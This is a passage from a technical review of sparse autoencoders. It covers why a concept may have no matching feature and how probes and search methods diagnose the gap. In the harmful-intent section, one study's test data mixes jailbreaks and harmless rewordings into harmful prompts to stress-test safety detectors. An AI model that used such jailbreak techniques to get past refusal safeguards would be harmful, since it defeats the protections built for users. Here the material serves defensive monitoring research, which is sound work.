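|---|---|---|---|---|
| "egg" | $\mathbf{a}_1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $\mathbf{a}_1$ |
| "elephant" | $\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$ | $1 - \delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{a}_1 = \mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$ |

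The rebuilt activation is perfect for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The sparsity penalty does. Let $p_1$ be the probability of an E-word other than "elephant", and $p_2$ the probability of "elephant". The average total activation of the two features is

$$p_1 + p_2\big[(1 - \delta) + 1\big] = p_1 + p_2\,(2 - \delta)$$

This total falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with E" feature does not fire on "elephant". If $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, the total drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

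The argument leaves out the length of the decoder vectors, which the loss given earlier for Claude 3 Sonnet includes. With it, the "elephant" feature adds $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to the penalty when it fires, and the total penalty at $\delta = 1$ is about 0.27. The reduction is smaller, but the penalty still falls throughout the range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$. In a Top-K SAE, full absorption frees one of the $K$ places for another feature, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in those SAEs too.

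The main example from a real model is a Gemma-2-2B feature that detects tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect if the probe's direction was first removed from the feature.

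The algebra assumes that concepts always have the same strength and that the specific one never appears without the general one. In simulations that relaxed these assumptions, absorption became partial. When the general concept's strength varied somewhat, its feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 with both concepts present at full strength, and did not fire when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. When the specific concept appeared alone 5 per cent of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 with both present. A researcher who counts only strong activations would miss many of these cases.

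Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only if the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

### The concept is mixed into other features

Absorption needs a dictionary with room for both concepts. If there is room for only one, the feature for that concept can also include part of the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single feature on two concepts, a general one present in 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one present in a fifth of those.

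A short calculation shows why the concepts mix. Suppose the feature fires with strength 1 whenever the general concept is present. If its decoder direction is $\mathbf{a}_1$, it misses $\mathbf{a}_2$ on 5 per cent of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. The error is smallest, at 0.04, when the decoder direction is the average activation over the inputs where the feature fires, $\mathbf{a}_1 + 0.2\,\mathbf{a}_2$. The SAE they trained learned a similar mixture, in which the specific concept's share was about a quarter of the general one's. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent the mixing, because adding some of $\mathbf{a}_2$ does not make the feature fire more often.

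Hedging can also occur between concepts that do not form a hierarchy. When two concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature for one included a negative component of the other, which had no feature of its own. When the two were independent, the feature included none of the other concept, but the decoder's fixed vector $\mathbf{d}_0$ absorbed it.

To look for hedging in a language model, the researchers added one feature to an 8,192-feature SAE of Gemma-2-2B and continued training. The new feature fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. Among the existing features, the one that lost the largest component along the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The "rel" feature had apparently represented part of the stylesheet concept before that concept had its own feature. In a wider comparison, hedging was far worse in narrow dictionaries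 but was still present at 65,536 features.

Features also mix concepts when too few features may fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this by training SAEs with different values of L0, the average number of features that fire per token. The data came from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 at 11, the SAE learned all 50 concepts correctly. With L0 at 5, mixing affected every feature. The mixed dictionary had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary held to the same L0. Training therefore leads away from the correct dictionary, and in a smaller experiment it did so even when the SAE started there. Setting L0 too high also mixed concepts but left many features correct.

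They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. In their example, when L0 is too low, a feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. Someone who takes the closest feature from a public dictionary should expect it to contain traces of concepts that often or rarely appear alongside the intended one.

### The concept does not fit a single direction

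All these mechanisms can operate even when every concept has its own direction, but some concepts don't have one. The days of the week, for example, are arranged in a circle. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that the type of SAE limits which concepts it can find. Before any sparsity limit applies, a ReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept that has other concepts on every side. In a Top-K SAE, the fixed $K$ may be too small for a concept that needs many dimensions.

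In one study's synthetic data, ReLU features had low F1 scores on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. A design introduced in the same study, which measures distances from learned points, scored well on both that cluster and a separable one. Similar failures appeared in a small model trained on formal languages and in the vision model DINOv2. It is less clear how often large language models represent concepts this way.

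Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a less pessimistic account of curved arrangements in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They show that ordinary features can produce a curved arrangement if their activations are correlated, and that small sets of SAE features can reproduce the arrangements of dates and colours. If this is common, a small group of features captures many such concepts, even though no single feature matches them.

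A concept that appears to be a single thing in the model's behaviour may also be spread over several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. Steering along any of them makes the model refuse more often, and the choice of direction mainly affects how it refuses, for instance by citing a policy or asking for clarification. A search for the refusal feature could therefore find several features that each partly match in direction and have much the same effect on how often the model refuses.

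### The category may exist only for the researcher

People can define categories that a model has no use for, and no SAE will find a feature for those. A possible example is answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 SAE features for answerability on several datasets and found that features that worked on one kind of question transferred inconsistently to others. Either the model may have no general notion of an answerable question, only separate cues for different kinds of question, or the SAEs may have failed to isolate the general notion.

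In the answerability study, linear probes on the full activations outperformed SAE features on the kind of question the probes were trained on. But a probe can learn any category that can be predicted from the activations, even if the model never uses it as a category. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model has a unit for the SAE to find.

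### Whether a larger dictionary would fill the gap

One response to a missing feature is to train a larger SAE, in the hope that with enough features every concept will get one. Stitching experiments partly test this by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. An added feature that improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction carries new information, while one that worsens it carries information the smaller SAE already had, which the reconstruction now includes twice.

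Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs of GPT-2 small with 768 and 1,536 features. They called a feature of the larger SAE "novel" if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every feature of the smaller one, and a "reconstruction" feature otherwise. They then added each feature to the smaller SAE on its own:

| Group | Features | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
|---|---|---|---|
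| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One novel feature in the larger SAE fired on "make sure". The closest feature in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, fired on words like "suggest" and "note", so anyone using it as a proxy for "make sure" would have been studying a different concept. Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent.

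These results are encouraging for larger dictionaries, at least at this size. The larger SAE had 768 extra features, and 657 of its features were novel, so most of the growth seems to have gone to new information. But the threshold of 0.7 that separates the groups is somewhat arbitrary, and it misclassified about a fifth of the features when judged by the change in error.

Leask and colleagues also examined what features in a large dictionary consist of. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It approximated each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others, and the one for "Android" into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model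 picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdowns are incomplete.

Leask and colleagues use these results to argue against a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, and meta-SAEs show that features in large ones are divisible. Paulo and Belrose found that different seeds give different features, which counts against uniqueness. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes describe the model at different levels of detail, and researchers should try several sizes and pick the one that suits their task.

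Peng, Kleinberg and Garg disagree, arguing that a general feature that splits as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, few of which are active on any input. Under this assumption, they prove that a growing dictionary with the right sparsity recovers more and more of these features, starting with the most common. For example, a dictionary with only one feature available for pets, dogs and cats will learn a mixture that fires on all pets. With two, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general pet feature disappears. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

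They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the decoder directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Some general features also disappeared and came back. The table gives the recall of the best feature for the prefix "a", on inputs with three longer prefixes:

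| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

These dictionaries differed in sparsity as well as size: the two smaller ones allowed 32 active features per text, and the largest allowed 128. When the researchers allowed 128 at every size, the dip in the middle disappeared, which suggests that too strict a sparsity limit was the main cause of the splitting.

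This may explain much of the disagreement. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the number of features rose from 768 to 98,304. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that L0 is typically set too low. If it was too low in these dictionaries, the composite features may result from that setting. Nobody has yet shown that general features return in the token-by-token activations of a text-generating language model, where most researchers look for concepts.

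The theory also assumes that a specific concept can be more strongly active than the general one, which matters for absorption. In the earlier algebra, the "starts with E" feature would then need a negative activation on some inputs. ReLU does not allow this, so absorption would make the reconstruction less accurate. The simulations with varying strengths suggest that this weakens absorption without always preventing it. The proof also guarantees recovery for only a small share of the dictionary. If the frequency of the $r$-th most common concept is proportional to $1/r^2$, the guaranteed number grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, so the guarantee would cover about 10 times as many concepts in a dictionary 100 times larger. The SAEs in their simulations recovered far more than the guaranteed minimum.

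### Which causes more training could remove

Even if atomic features exist, a researcher's concept may not be one of them. The reason a feature is missing determines whether another round of training would produce it.

| Why the feature is missing | Would more training help? |
|---|---|
| The training text hardly contains the concept | Yes, on text that contains it more often; a much larger dictionary might also work |
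| Narrower or composite features have replaced it | Perhaps, with a higher L0; a larger dictionary at the same L0 can make it worse |
| A specific feature has absorbed part of it | Only partly; a higher L0 reduces absorption, while a larger dictionary tends to increase it |
| The dictionary is too narrow, so the concept is mixed into other features | Mostly, with a larger dictionary |
| L0 is wrong | Yes, by training again with a better value |
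| The concept does not fit a single direction | Not with the same type of SAE, though another type might find it |
| The model has no such unit | No |

Making the dictionary larger reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no single size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. L0 is also hard to correct late in training. In the experiments with 50 known concepts, SAEs recovered when the researchers lowered an L0 that had started too high, but kept many of their mixed features when the researchers raised one that had started too low.

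Researchers often do not know which cause applies. When the Pile SAE failed to reconstruct the refusal direction, Kissane and colleagues could say only that the relevant concepts were either missing or "shattered across many latents". Training an SAE on chat text largely solved the problem, but the cause is still unclear, because the new text could have supplied a missing concept or made a scattered one common enough to get its own feature.

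## Finding where a missing concept is lost

A researcher who finds no feature for a concept can narrow down the reason by training four classifiers on the same labelled examples. Each tests whether the concept can be detected at a different stage between the model's activation and a single SAE feature. The stage where the score drops suggests what went wrong.

### Four readouts

| Readout | Input | What a low score or a drop suggests |
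|---|---|---|
| Raw probe | The activation $\mathbf{x}$ | A linear classifier cannot read the concept at this layer, or the labels are poor |
| Reconstruction probe | The rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ | The SAE has discarded part of the concept |
| All-features probe | Every feature activation $f_1(\mathbf{x}), \dots, f_F(\mathbf{x})$ | The probe has overfitted |
| Best single feature | One feature activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ | The concept is spread over several features |

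The table blames overfitting for a drop at the all-features probe because the decoder is linear. A reconstruction probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ computes

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + b = (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_0 + b) + \sum_{i=1}^{F} (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the features, with weight $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ on feature $i$. The all-features probe can therefore read anything the reconstruction probe can. In practice it may score lower, because a dictionary has far more features than the activation has dimensions, which gives the probe more weights to overfit. It may also score higher than the reconstruction probe, and even higher than the raw probe, because ReLU makes each feature a non-linear function of the activation.

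k-sparse probes use $k$ of the SAE's features, rather than all of them or just one. The smallest $k$ that gives a good score indicates how widely the SAE has spread the concept.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a good single feature. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a simple linear autoencoder whose decoder $W$ has perpendicular columns of length 1. Multiplying $W$ by any rotation $Q$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged for every input, since

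$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = W Q Q^{\top} W^{\top} = W W^{\top}$$

Rotating the features can leave the reconstruction intact but change how well each feature matches a concept. Suppose that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent features with equal variance, and that $z_1$ tracks the concept perfectly. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt{2}$. A probe on both can recover $z_1$ by subtracting the second from the first, but each alone has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the concept, ignoring sign. The sparsity penalty stops a real SAE from rotating its features freely, but absorption can also weaken a feature's match to the concept while leaving the reconstruction intact.

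### What the raw probe can establish

The raw probe is the reference for the other three readouts, so its errors affect the whole diagnosis. A low score may come from the labels. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, studied a model that predicts three-dimensional protein structure. Their raw probe for helices, a common structural element, had an F1 of only 0.41 when they scored it against SwissProt, a database that labels only experimentally characterized regions. It reached 0.85 against labels that cover every residue (the units that make up a protein). Ninety per cent of the apparent false positives were helices that SwissProt had left unlabelled.

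Whether a matching feature turns up can also depend on the layer. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained SAEs on PolarBERT, which estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the IceCube detector in Antarctica. They found a feature for depth in the detector at layer 2, with an AUROC of 0.986, but at layer 8 the best feature reached only 0.598 and none passed their tests. Someone who had trained an SAE only at layer 8 would have recorded depth as missing.

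As with answerability, a high probe score does not show that the model uses the information. In Boltz-1, a probe direction for strands, another structural element, detected them with an F1 of 0.78. Jedryszek and colleagues added that direction to the activations to test whether the model would predict more strands. The share of residues in strands did not change, whereas the same test for helices and coils raised their shares by 0.039 and 0.061. They suspect that Boltz-1 determines strands in a separate representation of pairs of residues, which their edit could not reach. If so, the probe detected a copy of the information that does not affect which strands the model predicts.

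A feature can also matter to one part of a model but not another. PolarBERT has a clear feature for bright events with little noise. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed it, the error in the predicted direction rose by 0.034 degrees, about as much as when they removed unrelated features that fire equally often (0.024 degrees). They then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the model's error, and that output did depend on the feature.

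Even a raw probe that works well on familiar data may fail on new combinations of concepts. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data pairs concept 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linear probes can fail on the unseen pair. A researcher should therefore test all four readouts both on held-out examples from the training source and on data from a different source.

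### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test in a study published in March 2025. Their concept was harmful intent, meaning that a user's prompt asks the model to do something harmful or help someone else do it. The label depended only on the prompt, not on whether the model complied. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few interpretable features should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

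The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The unfamiliar data came from other sources and included a second set of harmful requests, ordinary chat, and harmless prompts that look toxic.

The researchers made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing, to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful prompts harmless by changing what the user wanted, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Some jailbreaks and some of these harmless rewordings appeared only in the unfamiliar data. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 held-out examples from the same sources and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

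| | Training data | Held out, same sources | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the raw probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when probing the reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same loss after fine-tuning the SAE on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The raw probe was almost perfect everywhere, so the activations contained the information. The reconstruction probe was just as good on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data its AUROC fell to about 0.95, so it ranked a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about one time in 20, compared with one time in 1,000 or less for the raw probe. Someone who tested only on held-out examples from the same sources would have concluded that the SAE preserved the concept.

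No single feature could separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features separated them almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers did not train a probe on all features at once.

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for why the sparse probes fell short:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it.
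- The SAE may have learned the basic concepts but not cleanly, so that a sparse probe picks up other things with them.
- Some of the directions that make up the concept may be missing from the dictionary, which forces the probe to approximate them with the features it has.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns in the training data just as well as the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

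They guess that all four contribute. Better SAEs could fix unclean or missing features but would not help if the concept itself is complicated. That first explanation is harder to reconcile with the raw probe's success, since a linear probe should have had trouble with unfamiliar data if harmful intent were vague or depended on the labellers' opinions.

The performance gap between the reconstruction probe and the raw probe is the best evidence for missing directions. If the concept were a complicated one made of well-learned parts, it would still be present in the rebuilt activation, and the two probes would have performed equally well. Missing directions could also explain why the gap was so small on familiar data, where a probe can rely on substitutes. For example, a feature for requests to count words would identify some of the harmless rewordings in the training data but would not help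 with the unfamiliar ones, some of which ask for synonyms instead. This explanation is a conjecture, since the researchers did not trace the errors to particular features.

The comparison may also be slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting features, the researchers noticed that one of those that best separated the two datasets did so by responding to question marks, since only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Without the SAE, these differences would presumably have stayed in the data, and the raw probe would have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar data.

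### Losses at the last stage

In several other models, most of the loss occurs between the all-features probe and the best single feature. The table below includes results from *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026). $R^2$ is the share of a quantity's variance that a probe predicts.

| Concept | Model | Measure | Raw probe | All features | Best single feature |
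|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | Boltz-1 | F1 | 0.85 | about 97% of raw | 0.73 |
| Strand | Boltz-1 | F1 | 0.82 | about 97% of raw | 0.51 |
| Duration of an event | PolarBERT | $R^2$ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Straightness of a track | PolarBERT | $R^2$ | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Concentration of light | PolarBERT | $R^2$ | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Laughter | CosyVoice3 | AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

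The 97 per cent for Boltz-1 is an overall figure for the part of the model that processes the protein's sequence. In the part that generates atomic coordinates, the all-features probe recovered about 82 per cent of the raw score, so the SAE itself seems to have lost more information there.

For PolarBERT, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also counted how many of the 1,024 features a probe needed to reach 90 per cent of the all-features score. It needed 32 for duration, 128 for straightness and 256 for the concentration of light. These are upper limits, because the selection method added features one at a time and may have missed a smaller set. Even so, a concept that needs anywhere near 128 features has no useful single proxy in that dictionary. No single feature passed the tests for the model's own error either, although a raw probe could predict which events the model would get wrong, with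 an AUROC of 0.925.

Accuracy for light concentration also fell before the last stage, from 0.60 to 0.51, even though the SAE's reconstruction explained 99.4 per cent of the variance in the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately and still lose a particular concept, because the concept may depend on the small share of variance left unexplained.

The way researchers choose the best single feature affects its score. Koriagin and colleagues took the feature with the largest weight in the all-features probe, which may not be the best one on its own, so 0.70 may understate how well a single feature can do. Jedryszek and colleagues selected and scored features on the same data, which favours features that match by luck. On some rare concepts the chosen feature beat the raw probe, which they had scored on held-out proteins. To measure how much luck contributed, they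 shifted the labels along each protein, repeated the search and compared the two scores.

### When features do better than raw activations

The largest comparison covers 113 classification tasks, from identifying front-page headlines to recognizing logical entailment. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained probes on 16 or 128 of them. To test whether these probes would help someone who already had standard methods, they chose the method that did best on validation data for each task and recorded its score on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the candidates.

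Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score under ordinary conditions and didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. The researchers also compared SAE probes directly with a raw probe when labels were deliberately wrong or test data was unlike the training data, and the SAE probes again had no advantage.

One feature seemed to match the phrase "living room" perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether accidental patterns explained such failures, by having a language model rank features by relevance and dropping the least relevant ones. This improved performance on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than performance had fallen on unfamiliar data. At least on these tasks, the main problem was that relevant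 features did not carry over to new data.

A single feature can also match a concept better than the dataset's labels do. One feature fired on ungrammatical sentences but had an AUROC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. Three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences by majority vote, and the new labels differed from the originals in 25 per cent of cases. On these disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the new labels more often than a 128-feature probe did, and the raw probe agreed least. The probes had apparently learned some of the mistakes in the original labels. Label errors do not always explain the gap between a raw probe and a single feature, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found such a gap in synthetic data where every label was correct.

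Some studies have found that classifiers work better on features than on raw activations. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. The feature classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and the SAEs had been trained on extra biology text. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, features reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better.

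Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain the advantage. Bricken and colleagues also took the highest value of each raw dimension over the prompt, which works poorly because single dimensions rarely mean anything. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared features pooled by their highest value with raw probes on the last token, the features did better on 19.6 per cent of tasks. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once they added a raw probe that learns which tokens to attend to. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared during the project once they found a strong baseline.

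Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and it did about as well as the others. One possible reason is that the sparsity penalty shrinks feature activations, which leaves part of each feature in the error. Finding a concept in the error therefore does not show that the features lack it.

Stronger evidence for features comes from a system in commercial use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector for names, addresses and other personal information in messages to a company's AI agent. The developers trained it on artificial messages to protect privacy, then tested it on real ones. Classifiers on SAE features found more of the personal information than classifiers on raw activations, including those that learned which tokens to attend to.

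Goodfire lists possible reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from artificial to real data may have been larger, the dictionary was smaller relative to the activation, and the task was to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, and the features had no advantage on English alone. The best classifiers on both sides were non-linear, so the result does not contradict findings about linear probes. A smaller study of protein designs, *SAEBER Sparse Autoencoders for Biological Entity Risk*, reports a 0.054 AUROC advantage for features, but its margin of error was about 0.10 because it used only 275 sequences.

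These disagreements matter for the four readouts because the classifier or the pooling method could cause a change in score between two stages. So a drop is informative about the SAE only if everything except the input stays the same.

### Accurate probes with inaccurate directions

Features can also score highly even when they match poorly in direction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the tests in SAEBench, a widely used benchmark suite, by applying versions of them to the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs, again with 4,096 features each, and assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common directions, leaving the rest outside the dictionary.

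For each direction in the dictionary, a probe had to tell from 16 features whether that direction was active. Its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE. But the MCC, the average similarity between learned and true directions, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the same SAEs. A similarity of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees. The probe can still succeed because it only needs activations that separate the two classes, and it can use other features to correct for one feature's errors.

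Chanin added control tasks on directions outside the dictionary. The SAEs are not expected to have features for these directions, so an SAE with better features should not score better on them. If it does, the test is measuring something other than feature quality. The table shows the rank correlation between each of two tests and the MCC. A correlation of 1 means that the test and the MCC rank the SAEs in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

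| Test | Directions inside the dictionary | Directions outside it (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on 4 features | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Probe on 16 features | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, removing 10 features | −0.03 | 0.42 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to a probe for one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts are unaffected. It fails the control because its scores track SAE quality only where they should not. Sparse probing broadly passes, but with 16 features it separates good SAEs from mediocre ones less well because nearly all score close to 1. Harder tasks helped, and the correlation for 16 features rose to 0.82 when the target combined directions inside and outside the dictionary, as a researcher's concept may well do.

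Two further controls used an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the features, so each feature wrote the wrong vector. In the other, he replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and kept the average number of active features the same.

| SAE | Accuracy of a 5-feature probe | Score for editing facts separately |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.290 |
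| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to the probe because the probe uses only feature activations, which come from the encoder. The random SAE's accuracy of 0.744 is a more useful baseline than the 0.5 expected from guessing, since a feature set that scores 0.75 on these tasks is barely better than a random SAE. The right-hand column comes from RAVEL, a test that uses features to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether other facts stay the same. RAVEL scores depend on what the features write back into the model, and the SAE with a shuffled decoder did no better than a random one.

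## Choosing a substitute feature

A researcher who decides to use an existing feature has to find it among tens of thousands or millions. Four common search procedures differ in what the researcher must supply and in how they tend to fail.

| Procedure | Input | Score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the labels | A word or phrase for the concept | Match between the phrase and the label | The label describes only the strongest activations |
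| Run prompts | Texts that contain the concept | Activation strength, or firing on every prompt | The feature responds to something else in the texts |
| Rank on a contrast set | Examples with and without the concept | Mean difference, Cohen's d, AUROC or F1 | The top score comes from luck or from an accidental difference between the groups |
| Compare directions | A vector for the concept, or a known feature | Cosine similarity | The closest direction belongs to a related concept |

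### Searching the labels

The quickest way to find a substitute is to search a dictionary's labels for a word such as "deception". The results are only as good as the labels, which are usually based on a feature's strongest activations. Checks on the labels can also focus on these activations. For example, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) prompts a model to judge features and tells it that the span with the maximum activation is "the primary evidence".

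A feature's weaker activations may cover a wider range of texts than its strongest ones. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tried to capture more of this range by giving each feature several labels. They took 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a feature's activations, sorted them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model describe each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. The descriptions were close to normal quality for the top quarter of activations but worse for the rest.

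They also tested whether a feature activates on texts that fit its label, which is what a label search relies on. A language model wrote 10 texts to fit each label, and the researchers compared the feature's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. For SAE features of GPT-2 small and Gemma, the average AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.58, depending on the labelling method, which is close to chance. Their formula may make the features look worse than they are, because it gives no credit for ties. A feature that fired on 40 per cent of the fitting texts and on nothing else would score 0.40 by that formula, but its usual AUROC would be 0.70. Even so, a label search has worked poorly if the feature it finds fails to activate on most texts written to fit the label.

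Some labels cannot be checked. To choose training examples for chat models, Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, ranked about 65,000 features of a Gemma 3 12B SAE by how strongly and steadily they fired on two instruction datasets. The same four features ranked highest on both. They looked these up on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature labels and examples. Three had no activation records, so nobody could check their labels against the texts behind them, and one of the three had no label either. The fourth was labelled "numbers after quotes", but its top examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's".

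Labels should be less vague if the labelling model also sees text that does not activate the feature. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the model receives ten documents that activate the feature and ten that do not. This method cannot show that a feature activates reliably, however. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that features which look interpretable on their top examples can fail to activate when the text is paraphrased.

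A label search can also miss a good feature that has an unexpected label, as the AxBench results showed, so a failed search is weak evidence that the dictionary lacks the concept.

### Prompts with and without the concept

A researcher can avoid depending on labels by running the model on a text that contains the concept and listing the features that fire. Templeton and colleagues used this as their main search method on Claude 3 Sonnet, with labels as a guide to what each feature meant. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features in the largest dictionary represented:

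- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges
- names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

If the dictionary had lacked a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, any of the other features that fire on it could have been used as a substitute. The feature for the word "bridge" would have produced false positives on every other bridge, and the landmark feature would have produced them on places with no bridge. A single prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge cannot distinguish these candidates, because they all fire on it.

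The most active features on a prompt often reflect its wording. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked how John feels. Apart from features that fire at the start of any text, the three most active on average included one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". A feature for sadness was not among the three, although it was one of the two that contributed most to the answer "sad". Researchers can instead rank features by their effect on the output, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the features selected this way often depend on the training seed.

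Using several prompts helps remove features that respond to wording. Templeton and colleagues kept only the features that fired on every prompt in a set, and sometimes had a Claude model write varied prompts on a theme, such as AIs pretending to be good. This filter can be too strict for a substitute feature. A feature with a recall of 0.60 fires on all five prompts in a set with a probability of only $0.6^5$, or about 0.08, if its misses are independent. Allowing one or two misses would keep more of these features, but also more irrelevant ones.

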